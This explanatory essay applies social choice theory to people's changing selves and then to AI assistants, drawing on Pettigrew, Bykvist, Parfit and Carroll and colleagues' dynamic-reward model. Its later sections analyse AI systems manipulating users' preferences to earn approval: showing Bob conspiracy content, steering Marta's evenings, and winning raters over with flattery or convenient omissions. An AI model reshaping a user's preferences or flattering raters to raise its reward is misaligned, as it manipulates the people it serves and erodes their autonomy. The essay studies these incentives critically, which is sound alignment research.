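# When an AI assistant shapes the future selves whose preferences it is meant to serve

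## What does it mean to let a person's successive selves vote?

People's preferences change over the years, so anyone who acts for another person over a long period has to decide whether to follow the preferences she had when she gave her instructions, those she has now, or those she will have when the results arrive. Designers of AI assistants, software that carries out a person's requests and may deal with her daily, now face the same question. One family of answers comes from social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one group decision. This approach treats a single person as a kind of group, made up of herself at twenty, at forty and at seventy, and a good decision for her takes account of what all of them want.

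*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food. If the assistant refuses, it overrides what she wants now. If it orders the food, it defeats the purpose of her first instruction, which was to constrain her later choices. The usual methods of training AI systems don't resolve this because, as Carroll and colleagues note, they assume that preferences never change.

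A self, or time-slice, is Alice as she is during one stretch of her life, with the preferences she has then. Local utility is the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's term for how much one self values a whole possible life, including the parts that other selves live through. The electorate is the set of selves whose preferences count when someone assesses an option. Since no one can consult a past or future self, the vote is a calculation that the present self, or an assistant acting for her, makes using knowledge or guesses about the others.

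### Four ways to count

Suppose Alice has three selves (this year's, next year's and the one ten years on) and the assistant can either hold to the refusal or order the food. The numbers below are local utilities on a common scale, taken from a pair of three-voter examples that Pettigrew (2018) uses in *Choosing for Changing Selves* to compare methods of counting.

| | Self 1 | Self 2 | Self 3 | Total | Average |
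|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: refuse | 10 | 4 | 7 | 21 | 7 |
| Case A: order | 1 | 5 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Case B: refuse | 5 | 1 | 6 | 12 | 4 |
| Case B: order | 4 | 10 | 4 | 18 | 6 |

Under majority rule, the option that more selves prefer wins, so refusing wins two to one in both cases. But in case B, the two selves who prefer refusal hardly care, while the one who wants the food cares a great deal, and majority rule ignores this difference. Another problem is that no method that uses only rankings can meet three modest conditions together, as the economist Kenneth Arrow proved. The conditions are that the group follows its members when they all agree, that no single member always gets her way, and that the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two. Pettigrew thinks the loss of information about strength of preference is the more basic defect.

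The total rule adds up the local utilities. Refusing wins case A by 21 to 9, and ordering wins case B by 18 to 12.

The average rule divides each total by the number of selves, so refusing wins case A by 7 to 3 and ordering wins case B by 6 to 4. The total and the average always give the same winner when every option has the same number of selves, but they can give different winners when the numbers differ. For example, three selves at 6 each have a higher total than two selves at 8 each (18 against 16) but a lower average.

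Under unanimity, one option beats another only if every self prefers it. Self 2 dissents in both of Alice's cases, so the rule ranks neither option above the other. It would rank one salad above another if all three selves preferred it. Economists use a version of this test, the Pareto criterion, for people whose selves disagree about when to spend and when to save. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, object that it leaves many plans unranked. Alice's dilemma is what Carroll and colleagues call normatively ambiguous, because no course of action is best by every set of preferences she could come to have.

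Even an option that everyone prefers can leave the group worse off on average. Pettigrew imagines two friends, Maura and Noni, who are thinking of seeing a film called *Washington*, which is either a biography of the president or a political drama. Maura would give the biography a utility of 3 and the drama −5; Noni's utilities are the reverse. Each is 75 per cent sure that the film is the kind she likes, so each expects a utility of 1 from going, against 0 for staying at home, and both want to go. Yet whichever film is showing, one of them gets 3 and the other −5, an average of −1. They agree only because they hold opposite beliefs about the film. Pettigrew concludes that a group should combine its members' beliefs and their utilities separately, rather than simply combine the preferences that result.

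### Pettigrew's weighted sum

Pettigrew came to the problem while deciding whether to adopt a child, when he thought parenthood might change what he valued. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), his blog post summarising the book, describes the present self as holding the power to decide for the whole collective of selves for a while, then handing it on to the next self. Because its decisions affect the other selves, the present self has to take their values into account along with its own.

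The present self should therefore decide by global utility, Pettigrew's term for the weighted combination of the local utilities. In a slightly simplified notation, the value of an option *a* is:

V(a) = Σₛ Pₐ(s) × [ Σᵢ αₛᵢ × Uₛᵢ(a) ]

Each *s* is one way things might turn out, described fully enough to include what the person values at every stage of her life. Pₐ(s) is how probable the present self thinks *s* is if she takes option *a*. Uₛᵢ(a) is the local utility that her *i*-th self in *s* gives to the resulting life, and αₛᵢ is that self's weight. Within each *s* the weights are zero or more and add up to one. The sum in brackets is the global utility of one possible life, and the outer sum averages these global utilities, weighting each by the probability of that life. She should take the option with the highest V.

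One of Pettigrew's characters, Aneri, has to choose between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. She currently gives police work a utility of 3 and conservation work 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and will then give police work 10. If she takes the conservation job, her values will stay the same. If we ignore her past selves and give her present self a weight of α and her later self 1 − α, the police career scores 3α + 10(1 − α), and the conservation career scores 5 for any α. The police career therefore scores higher when α is below 5/7. With equal weights it scores 6.5 to conservation's 5, although her present self prefers conservation.

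The formula contains everyone's utilities but only the present self's beliefs because beliefs aim at the truth, and a reasonable person's current beliefs already account for what she used to think and what she expects to learn. On the subjectivist view that Pettigrew adopts, utilities have no such shared aim. Members of a group have a complaint if a decision-maker consults only her own tastes, but not if she relies on her best estimate of the facts.

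Pettigrew's argument for averaging is geometrical. He represents each self as a point whose coordinates are her utilities for the various outcomes. The possible weighted averages fill the space between the points. A compromise outside that space departs from every self's values more than it has to, because some other compromise is closer to all of them. Moving a compromise that is inside the space always takes it further from at least one self. The proof requires straight-line distance, or a measure that orders distances in the same way, and he defends that choice with a separate set of conditions.

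This leaves open how much weight each self should get. Pettigrew thinks that rationality puts few limits on the weights, and he offers considerations that a person may reasonably use to set them. The main one, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is that we should care more about the selves with whom we share more memories, beliefs and values. Pettigrew also rejects any requirement to weight all selves equally, because it could alienate a person from her own decisions.

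Giving past selves a vote is more contentious. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it strange for a person to decide partly on the basis of what she wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew answers with the example of Blandine, who for years wanted to be a musician. She gave up time with friends to practise, and also to study in case music paid too little. Then she lost interest in music and took up physics. Now, on the same day, she receives an invitation to join a band and an offer of a university place, which she would not have without the work her earlier selves did for the sake of music. Pettigrew argues that a present self who has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by earlier selves owes their preferences some weight. This is a plausible reply to Brandt, though it covers only past selves who gave something up. In Alice's case, closeness and indebtedness can favour different selves.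 The self who wants fast food is closest to her present self, but if she is healthier than she was, she owes that to the self who went without.

In her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri (2022) doubts that a theory with such loose weights can guide anyone. In her example, Fernando can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity, but he knows that once retired he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Giving more weight to the closest self favours charity. Fernanda faces the same choice, but she wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later, so the same reasoning favours the portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable to give the more generous self extra weight, but the theory can accommodate this just as easily as the opposite. Her objection seems to apply to any use of the formula by an assistant,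 because somebody has to supply the weights, and most of the disagreement about Alice is about what they should be.

### Comparing one self with another

A deeper doubt is whether adding the selves' utilities makes sense at all. A standard method measures one self's utilities with gambles. It assigns arbitrary numbers to her worst and best outcomes, say 0 and 100. If she finds a third outcome exactly as good as a 60 per cent chance of the best and a 40 per cent chance of the worst, its utility is 60. Because the two starting numbers are arbitrary, the method doesn't show that a 60 for Alice today is as much as a 60 for Alice in ten years. Adding the two may be like adding a Celsius temperature to a Fahrenheit one. The philosopher R. A. Briggs raised this problem for selves in 2015.

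The simplest remedy is to set every self's worst outcome at 0 and her best at 1. Pettigrew rejects this with the example of a man who keeps imagining worse and worse outcomes. Each new one becomes the zero point and moves other outcomes up the scale, so lemon ice cream gains value for him merely because he has imagined something dreadful.

Peitler and Schlag nevertheless derive rules of this kind from a set of conditions on fair and rational group choice. In one version, the worst and best outcomes are chosen only from the available options, so imagined horrors don't affect the scale. But adding a real option can change the scale, and with it the ranking of the existing options. Their rules also treat all selves alike, so they cannot give some selves extra weight for closeness or sacrifice.

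Pettigrew's own answer, which he calls the matching intervals solution, requires a person to compare differences in value, but not to say how intense a desire is in absolute terms. Suppose Aneri, now a police officer, recalls that she used to assign a utility of 2 to one life in the police and 3 to a slightly better one. She judges that the better life's value to her has since risen by as much as the old gap between the two, so its utility for her present self is 4 on the old scale. A second judgement of the same sort about another pair of outcomes fixes her whole new scale relative to the old one.

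This is less demanding than the alternatives, and people do say things like "I mind that far more than I used to". It still depends on a self who remembers accurately how much she once cared. The later self also does not exist yet when the decision is made, so the present self, or her assistant, has to predict the comparison the later self would make.

### A fixed list of voters

Standard social choice theory assumes that the list of voters is fixed before the count begins, as in an ordinary election. Whether this assumption holds for a person's successive selves depends on why her preferences change.

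Some of a person's preferences will change whatever they choose. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Erik, can pay an extra £50 into his pension now and receive a trip to a theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip today but expects to dislike it by then. His tastes will change with age whether he pays or not, so the same ninety-year-old gets a vote under both options. Aneri's values, however, depend on her choice, and the self who gives police work a 10 will exist only if she joins the police.

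Pettigrew builds this difference into his formula, in which the selves who live a possible life are the ones who assess it. The difference makes the problem of scales harder. If the list of voters is fixed, adding 5 to all of one voter's utilities raises every option's score equally and doesn't change the result. But adding 5 to all the utilities of Aneri's police self raises only the police career's score, because that self doesn't exist in the other life.

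Alice's change of mind could be of either sort. She might have drifted back to fast food on her own, in which case the assistant only has to weigh the preferences of a self who would have existed anyway. In Carroll and colleagues' version, the assistant's developers trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about her health raises her satisfaction more than encouraging her to eat well. It supports her unhealthy habits and she ends up truly satisfied, but the self who now votes for fast food exists because of what the assistant did.

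## What goes wrong when the choice decides which selves will exist?

An endogenous electorate is one whose members depend on which option the decision-maker chooses. An invented case shows how this affects the vote count. Marta's AI assistant will plan her evenings for the next six years. She has six selves, one for each year, and the first is her present self, who spends most evenings with a choir and a few old friends. In the first option, Leave, the assistant keeps arranging those evenings and lets her tastes develop by themselves. In the second, Cultivate, it gradually steers her towards evenings at home with films and conversation that it supplies, until she prefers them.

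Marta's natural selves are later selves with the preferences she would have had without the assistant's influence, and her cultivated selves are later selves whose preferences result from that influence. Each self assigns a local utility to each of the two six-year lives, Leave and Cultivate. Her present self and her natural selves give Leave 6 and Cultivate 2, while her cultivated selves give Leave 1 and Cultivate 9. These numbers are illustrative, and they assume a common scale for all the selves, which is hard to establish.

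| | Selves who prefer Leave | Selves who prefer Cultivate | Total for Leave | Total for Cultivate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electorate under Leave | 6 | 0 | 36 | 12 |
| Electorate under Cultivate | 1 | 5 | 11 | 47 |

If the assistant chooses Leave, all six of Marta's selves prefer Leave. If it chooses Cultivate, her present self still prefers Leave, but her five later selves outvote her. A self-endorsing option is one that wins among the selves who exist if the decision-maker takes it. Both of Marta's options are self-endorsing, whether we count votes or add up utilities, so the assistant could choose either and afterwards truthfully report that most of her selves approved. If we instead score each option by the selves who would exist under it and compare the two scores, Cultivate wins by 47 to 36.

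Policymakers have faced options of this kind. A nudge presents a choice in a way that steers people without removing any option, as when a cafeteria lists the healthy dishes first. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person, thinking clearly and with all the evidence, would afterwards judge herself better off for it. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses an objection that Sunstein later raised with the philosopher L. A. Paul. Some nudges change what a person values, and she then approves of the result only because of that change. Cultivate would pass Thaler and Sunstein's test, because the test depends only on the judgment of the selves that the assistant has produced.

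Pettigrew's remedy is to judge a nudge by the person's global utilities both before and after it. In his example, someone without children values that life at 12 and parenthood at 8, but after adopting he would value parenthood at 128 and the childless life at 4. Even if his present utilities get three quarters of the weight, parenthood scores higher, and Pettigrew accepts that a nudge towards adoption would be legitimate.

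The same weights would protect Marta's evenings with the choir, because Cultivate would score 3.75 and the alternative 6. Equal weights would not, since Cultivate would score about 7.8. If her present self has a weight of α and the five later selves share the rest, Cultivate scores 2α + 9(1 − α), which is below 6 only when α is above 3/7. Even if α were three quarters, Cultivate would win if the later selves each scored it above 18.

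*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007) shows why Marta could know how much she would enjoy Cultivate and still give it only a 2. Some preferences are conditional on their own persistence. For example, a man who wants to marry only if he would still want it as a husband loses the wish when he learns that he wouldn't. Ideals don't have this condition, so someone can want her future self to be honest and healthy even if that self would be dishonest and lazy. If Marta's loyalty to her friends is like that, learning that she would stop missing them gives her no reason to raise the 2, and may even alarm her.

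### When every option loses its own vote

It can also happen that neither option is self-endorsing, because each would produce a self who prefers the other. *Prudence for Changing Selves* (Bykvist 2006) describes a person considering marriage who knows that if she marries she will prefer being single, and that if she stays single she will prefer being married. In Bykvist's longer description a year later, marriage would give her perfectionist ideas that her own marriage could not live up to, while single life would leave her with easier standards. An adviser looking for an option that the resulting self will support will find none, but the person still has to either marry or stay single.

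Bykvist puts numbers on a case of this type, using positive numbers for lives that the person favours, negative ones for lives she dislikes and zero for indifference. If she leads the first life, she gives it −2 and the other life 0. If she leads the second, she gives the first 8 and the second 6. Either way she would rather have the other life. But in one she dislikes her life and in the other she is fairly pleased with it, so an option can lose its own vote and still be a good one. (Bykvist himself judges each life by how the person feels about it while she is leading it.)

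A more modest procedure would compare two options at a time and trust the result only when the selves from both lives agree. Bykvist has an example in which even this fails. There are three possible lives, and the person's ranking depends on which one she leads:

| Life she leads | Her ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| A | C, A, B |
| B | A, B, C |
| C | B, C, A |

The self who leads A and the self who leads B both prefer A to B. The selves who lead B and C both prefer B to C, and the selves who lead C and A both prefer C to A. These unanimous preferences form a circle, although no single ranking in the table is circular. With a fixed list of voters who each have a consistent ranking, unanimous preferences can never form a circle. They do here because each comparison has a different pair of voters.

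### Choices that decide who is born

The ethics of having children raises a similar problem, since a choice about when or whether to conceive helps decide who will exist to judge it. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Derek Parfit (2017) sorts choices by who would exist under each option. In a same-people choice, exactly the same people exist either way. In a same-number choice, the number of people is the same, but some or all of them differ. In a different-number choice, the number varies too.

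He illustrates these with three women. Ruth is pregnant, and unless she has a painless treatment her child will die of a disease at forty instead of living to eighty. Refusing the treatment would be worse for that child. Clare isn't pregnant yet. If she conceives now, her child will have the disease and die at forty, but if she waits two months she will have a different child who lives to eighty. Sarah can only have a child with the disease or no child at all.

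Most people think Clare ought to wait. But if she doesn't, her choice is not worse for the child she has, whose forty years are likely to be well worth living and who would otherwise never have existed. This is the non-identity problem. It arises for anyone who thinks an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* calls the person-affecting intuition. Parfit rejects the narrow version of this intuition and holds that it makes no moral difference that the bad effects are worse for nobody in particular. Others hold that Clare has some reason to wait, but a weaker one than Ruth has to accept the treatment. Clare and Sarah treat the children they have in the same way, and most people think Sarah does nothing wrong. So if Clare does wrong, it must be because of the other child she could have had.

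Parfit thinks people overlook the problem partly because of an ambiguity. "It would be worse for her child" is true of Clare if "her child" means whoever turns out to be her child, but false if it means one particular person. "Marta's self in year five" is ambiguous in the same way. On the view that cultivation produces a different self, Cultivate leads to a self who gives her life a 9 instead of one who would have given hers a 6. An assistant would then be mistaken to argue that Cultivate is good for Marta's self in year five because it raises her score from 6 to 9, since no self's score changes.

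In Parfit's terms, Leave and Cultivate are a same-number choice among selves. When a present self decides which future self will exist, she faces what Viganò (2023), in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, calls the intrapersonal non-identity problem. To get around it, Viganò proposes protecting what any future self would need to live by her own principles, such as health, education and an adequate income. A young athlete, for example, should get some general education alongside her training, in case a later self wants another career. This is sound advice for someone who doesn't know whom she will become, but it gives little help to Marta, who could be healthy, educated and solvent under either option.

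Marta's case isn't a pure example, because her present self exists under both options and objects to one of them. Pettigrew describes a case without such an objection. A person without children assigns parenthood a value of 128 and childlessness 120, and would keep those values if he stayed childless. If he became a parent, he would value parenthood at only 12 and childlessness at 8. He prefers parenthood now and would prefer it in either future, so only parenthood is self-endorsing. Yet Pettigrew thinks he should stay childless, with a slight regret, instead of living a life he would hardly value. If his present self gets three quarters of the weight and his future self gets the rest, staying childless scores 120 and parenthood scores 99.

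The parent has no complaint by his own standards, since he would value the childless life even less than the one he has. But if he had chosen otherwise, a different later self would have existed and valued his life at 120, and that counts against his choice. So a self who never exists can give him a reason to choose differently, just as Clare's reason to wait comes from a child she may never have.

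### Lives of different lengths

Leave and Cultivate both give Marta six selves. Suppose she has only six years left, and a third option, Extend, would give her ten years, and so ten selves. The assistant would fill her evenings with a strict medical regimen, and all ten selves would rate the resulting life 4. Extend beats Leave on the total rule, 40 to 36, but loses on the average rule, 4 to 6. In Parfit's terms this is a different-number choice, the kind he thinks raises the hardest questions.

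The total rule can favour Extend even if every self prefers Leave. Suppose that every self in either life gives Leave 6 and Extend 4. Extend still has the higher total because it has more selves to add up. The same rule leads to what Parfit calls the repugnant conclusion, that for any large group of people with very good lives, some much larger group with lives barely worth living would be better. In Marta's case, 361 yearly selves at 0.1 each would total 36.1, which is more than Leave's 36.

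Pettigrew's formula averages the scores that the selves in each possible life give it, because their weights add up to one. In his paper on nudging, Pettigrew calls this assumption about the weights innocent when every life contains the same number of selves. When the numbers differ, he thinks it is strong and possibly implausible, for the same reason that average utilitarianism is implausible. That theory ranks populations by average well-being, so adding a good life makes a population worse if the other lives are better. If Marta could add a seventh year to Leave, and the seventh self gave her life 5 while the others stayed at 6, the average would fall to about 5.9, and under Pettigrew's rule she should refuse the year. The rule can also favor adding a miserable self, since three selves at −6 have an average of −6, and a fourth at −2 raises it to −5.

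A critical level is a compromise between the two rules. It is subtracted from each self's score before the scores are added up, so an extra self improves a life only if her score is above that level.

| Critical level | Leave | Extend | Cultivate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 40 | 47 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 41 |
| 2 | 24 | 20 | 35 |
| 5 | 6 | −10 | 17 |

Leave and Extend tie at a critical level of 1, and Leave scores higher above that. Cultivate stays 11 ahead of Leave at every level, because the two contain equally many selves and the critical level subtracts the same amount from each. The average rule also favors Cultivate, at about 7.8 to Leave's 6. Someone who thinks the assistant should leave Marta alone needs an argument about which selves count, or how much, rather than a theory about the right number of selves.

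### Counting selves who may never exist

One proposal for possible people is to count only those who will exist whatever we choose. Of Marta's selves, only her present self counts, so Leave wins by 6 to 2. Many readers will like that verdict, but the rule reaches it by ignoring every later self whose existence depends on the choice. It would give the same answer even if the natural selves would be miserable. It also favors parenthood for Pettigrew's reluctant parent, by 128 to 120, because it doesn't count the self who will hardly value that life.

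Another proposal is to count every self who will actually exist. If the assistant is going to leave Marta alone, the actual selves are the natural ones, and Leave is right. If it is going to cultivate her, most of the actual selves favour Cultivate, and Cultivate is right. Bykvist objects that this rule can't help anyone decide, because Marta would have to know which option she was going to take before she could find out which was right, and by then she would have nothing left to decide. He adds that, under the rule, a life can be better for someone even though it would not be better for her if she led it. The single person in his marriage example prefers marriage, so marriage is better for her by her actual preferences, but it would stop being better as soon as she married.

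A defender of the rule could say that an option is right if the selves it produces would judge it at least as good as any other. Marta has two options that meet this test. The person considering marriage has none, yet Bykvist thinks that there is a right option in that case.

Both proposals exclude selves who might have existed but won't. Parfit's discussion of Clare suggests that this is a mistake, because what she does wrong depends on a child who is merely possible. Similarly, in Marta's case, if Cultivate is the wrong choice, part of the reason may be the natural selves it prevents. But the same argument applies equally to Leave, which prevents five selves who would have given their life a 9.

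### A new voter, or the same voter persuaded?

In the argument so far, a cultivated self counts as a new person, but perhaps Marta in year five is just Marta with different tastes. Similarly, when a voter changes her mind during an election campaign, we consider her the same voter, not someone the winning party created.

Pettigrew counts a person whose values change as at least two selves. Viganò treats a person's earlier and later selves as if they were distinct, and holds that they really are distinct if her core principles have changed. By that standard, a new liking for films would hardly make a new self, though giving up on loyalty to friends might. Parfit (1973) offers a way to see this as a matter of degree, since two parts of a life can share more or fewer connections of memory, character and intention. An assistant that changes Marta a little at a time weakens some of these connections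 and leaves others alone, so there may be no particular evening on which one self replaces another.

The first table is the same on either description, because the count uses only the scores, but the description affects who can complain. If Marta in year five is the same voter persuaded, she exists under both options, and the choice is a same-people choice like Ruth's. The non-identity problem disappears, since Cultivate can now be better or worse for one individual. But it is better by the preferences she ends up with (9 against 1) and worse by those she would otherwise have had (2 against 6), so to settle the dispute about Cultivate we still have to decide which preferences to use. Calling her persuaded does make it harder for the assistant to argue that nobody was there to be wronged.

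The comparison with new people is weaker in other ways too. A possible child has no earlier life, whereas each of Marta's possible later selves would inherit her friends, memories and promises. Her present self will also live through the start of the change and can object to it now, but no child can object to the timing of her own conception.

Small accidents also have much less effect on which future self exists than on which child is born. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a split-second delay at conception would very probably produce a different child, so almost anything a couple does beforehand affects who is born. But starting choir practice ten minutes late is unlikely to change what Marta values in year five. Most of what an assistant does for her will therefore hardly change which future selves' preferences count, and the problem is confined to influences that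 are strong or prolonged.

### Who may vote on who may vote?

Democratic theory has a version of this difficulty called the boundary problem, which is the question of who should take part in a given decision. *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (Arrhenius 2004) illustrates it with Northern Ireland. A unionist and an Irish nationalist could both be sincere democrats, yet the unionist might want a referendum across the United Kingdom, while the nationalist would regard those borders as arbitrary. Arrhenius argues in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* that a fair method of voting is not enough, because the group that uses it also has to be the right one.

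The political theorist Frederick Whelan argued in 1983 that democracy cannot solve this problem by its own methods. Before a vote, someone has to decide who may take part. If that decision also needs a vote, someone has to decide who may take part in that one, and so on without end. Marta's selves couldn't settle the question by voting either, because her natural selves and her cultivated selves could each vote that only their own kind counts.

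Arrhenius replies that Whelan has no reason to insist on the earlier vote. Many democrats accept the all-affected principle, which gives influence over a decision to the people it relevantly affects. To identify them, we need a theory of people's interests and an analysis of how each policy would affect them. This stops the regress, but Marta's interests may depend on which preferences she comes to have, so in her case we still face the difficulty when we work out the theory of interests.

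Another obstacle, which the philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007, is that often nobody can say whom a decision affects until someone has made it. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, illustrates this with a choice between two policies, one of which would change only A's situation and the other only B's. If only those whom the decision actually affects may vote, A alone should vote when the first policy is going to win, and B alone when the second is. Counting only the selves who will actually exist is circular in the same way. Goodin would include everyone whom the decision could possibly affect. He accepts that this would in principle give virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything, but Lagerspetz objects that the principle would then fail to set boundaries, which is its purpose.

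One could instead deny that the missing voters have a claim. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, Tännsjö argues that we cannot affect people who live several generations after us, so excluding them from our votes doesn't violate the all-affected principle. A parallel argument about later selves would leave Marta's present self to decide alone, which raises the problem of the reluctant parent again.

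Goodin's solution is at least manageable for one person with two options. The pool would contain Marta's present self, five natural selves and five cultivated ones. If each self gets one vote, Leave wins 6 to 5, and by total utility Cultivate wins 57 to 41. Unlike A and B, though, the natural and cultivated selves could never vote in the same election, because the existence of either group rules out the other.

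Each added option also adds selves to the pool. Bykvist sees no reason why the selves from a third life should affect the comparison between two others, and he gives an example in which they could. In each of two lives, a person would rate the first life 0 and the second 20. In a third life, she would rate the first 50 and the second 5. Without the third life's ratings, the second life wins by 40 to 0, and with them the first wins by 50 to 45. An added option could change Marta's result in the same way. Suppose that the assistant could also give her a taste for computer games, and that the five selves who had it would prefer the film evenings to the choir. Cultivate would then win the show of hands by 10 to 6, even if nobody ever meant to choose the games.

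## Can an assistant win the vote by producing selves who agree with it?

An assistant can win the vote this way under most simple ways of counting. Marta's present self objects to being steered towards evenings at home, but each later year adds a self who approves. If the assistant sums her selves' scores, the approvals eventually outweigh the objection. How soon this happens depends on which selves do the scoring and how far ahead the assistant looks.

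### A model in which preferences can change

Carroll and colleagues study this with an extension of the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a system that acts step by step. The standard version has the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that gives each step a number. The system looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. The number of steps it takes into account is its horizon.

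In a dynamic-reward decision process (DR-MDP), the person's reward function can change too. The model has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R⟩. S is the set of world states, Θ is the set of states of mind the person could be in, and A is the set of actions the AI can take. R(s, a, s′; θ) is the number she would give, in state of mind θ, to a step in which the AI takes action *a* and the world goes from *s* to *s′*. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world and the person will next be in *s′* and θ′. Since θ′ can depend on *a*, the AI's actions can change what she will want.

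Each θ corresponds to a possible self, but it scores single steps, whereas a local utility scores a whole life. Carroll and colleagues let θ include moods and beliefs as well as preferences, because current methods of learning what people want can't reliably separate the three. So a user who is just tired or misinformed may count as a different self.

To decide whether an AI has influenced someone, we need something to compare her with. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction baseline, which is how her reward function would develop if the AI always did nothing. An objective is a rule for scoring whole sequences of steps, and it creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best by that rule makes her reward function develop differently from the baseline:

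P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π\*) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π₀) for every optimal policy π\*

Here π₀ is the policy of doing nothing. If even one of the best policies left her preferences alone, the AI could get the top score without influencing her, so there would be no incentive to influence her.

### When influence pays for itself

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his usual self. Bob's usual self rates a step in which the AI shows him this material at −100, but as a conspiracy theorist he rates it at 100.

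Suppose the AI scores each step by what Bob thinks of it at the time and adds up the results. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward objective:

U = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ)

The first act of influence scores −100, because Bob is still his usual self when it happens, and each later one scores 100. If his usual self gives 0 to being left alone, the running totals are:

| Steps | Influence every time | Do nothing |
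|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 800 | 0 |

From the third step on, the assistant does better by influencing Bob. A small reward of 10 a step for leaving him alone wouldn't prevent this, because it would total only 30 by then.

The score Bob must give the conversion to prevent it depends on the AI's horizon. Over 100 steps, it would have to be below −9,900 to outweigh the 99 later approvals. This complicates a reply that defenders of the objective might make, that Bob should have scored the conversion below −100 if it is really so bad for him. Carroll and colleagues compare giving such a low score to strategic voting, in which Bob's usual self exaggerates to defeat his converted self. The converted self could do the same in return, and the two would go on exaggerating their scores forever.

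The same scores can also fit a much more welcome kind of influence. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She dislikes the nudges while she is tired but wants them once she has some energy. Carroll and colleagues treat her case as mathematically identical to Bob's, so no rule that uses only the scores can recommend nudging Diana and leaving Bob alone.

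Their Theorem 1 shows that the result doesn't depend on convenient numbers. It covers a person with two possible selves, one natural and one influenced. She changes only if the AI takes a particular action in a state it can reach. The change is permanent, and nothing in the model happens by chance. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time score per step, over an unlimited future, if the AI follows policy π from state *s* with the person in state of mind θ. Write N for the natural self, C for the influenced one, s₀ for the starting state and s′ for the state just after the influence. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive number ε,

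r̄(π, s′, C) − max r̄(π_N, s₀, N) > ε

where the maximum is over all policies π_N that never influence her. Then the real-time objective creates an influence incentive whenever the horizon is long enough. In other words, if an AI can keep the influenced self even slightly more satisfied than it could ever keep the natural self, a sufficiently far-sighted AI gets its best score by producing the influenced self.

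This is because the loss from influence is limited, while the benefit keeps growing. The AI needs a fixed number of steps to reach the right state and act, and loses a fixed amount of score, K, on the way. After that, its lead grows by more than ε per step on average, so the lead after H steps is at least roughly εH − K, which is positive once H exceeds K/ε. The early loss doesn't affect the long-run average, because a fixed loss divided by more and more steps shrinks towards zero. The model is also finite, so there are only finitely many alternatives to beat, and some horizon is long enough to beat them all.

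If we treat each of Marta's years as a step, her case meets the condition, since her cultivated selves rate their lives 9 and her natural selves rate theirs 6. Bob's case falls slightly outside the theorem because he changes back when the AI stops, but an AI that never stops gets the same result. The condition requires only that the influenced self give higher scores, and a person who has become easy to please will do that even if she is no better off.

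An AI can even win on the total without producing anyone who agrees with it. Carroll and colleagues give these scores for a single step:

| | AI does nothing | AI influences her |
|---|---|---|
| Natural self | 5 | 0 |
| Influenced self | 25 | 20 |

Both selves would rather the AI did nothing. But the real-time objective favours influencing her, because the influenced self gives everything higher scores. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Carroll and colleagues think the AI should respect a judgement that all of a person's selves share, and they see this case as further reason to doubt the real-time objective.

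### Scoring by the last self, or one step at a time

Many recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos a user sees, come close to the real-time objective. Their developers train them by trial and error to maximise clicks or viewing over time, and each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

An alternative is to let the person's last self score everything that happened. Carroll and colleagues call this the final reward objective:

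U = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ_H)

where θ_H is her state of mind at the end. It has some appeal, because people often judge events better with hindsight. But it removes the earlier self's objection from the count altogether. A single act of influence is enough in Bob's case, since by the end he is a conspiracy theorist and gives that act 100. Marta's assistant would compare a last self who gives Cultivate 9 with one who gives Leave 6, so it would cultivate her even if she had only one later year to live.

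Carroll and colleagues think this objective resembles the usual way of training chatbots with human feedback. Raters compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answer the raters prefer. Because raters judge an answer after it has already affected them, flattery, an authoritative tone or a convenient omission can all earn approval. The incentive is to influence the rater, who may not be the person who later uses the chatbot. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a later paper that discusses the DR-MDP, interprets training from human feedback in much the same way. It concludes that alignment is underdetermined without assumptions about which of a person's changing preferences should count.

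One way to stop the AI from chasing future approval is to make it look only one step ahead. Under this myopic objective, it picks whatever the current self scores highest and ignores later scores. It would leave Bob's usual self alone, because it would count the −100 and not the approvals that follow. But if Bob had become a conspiracy theorist in some other way, it would keep feeding him conspiracy theories.

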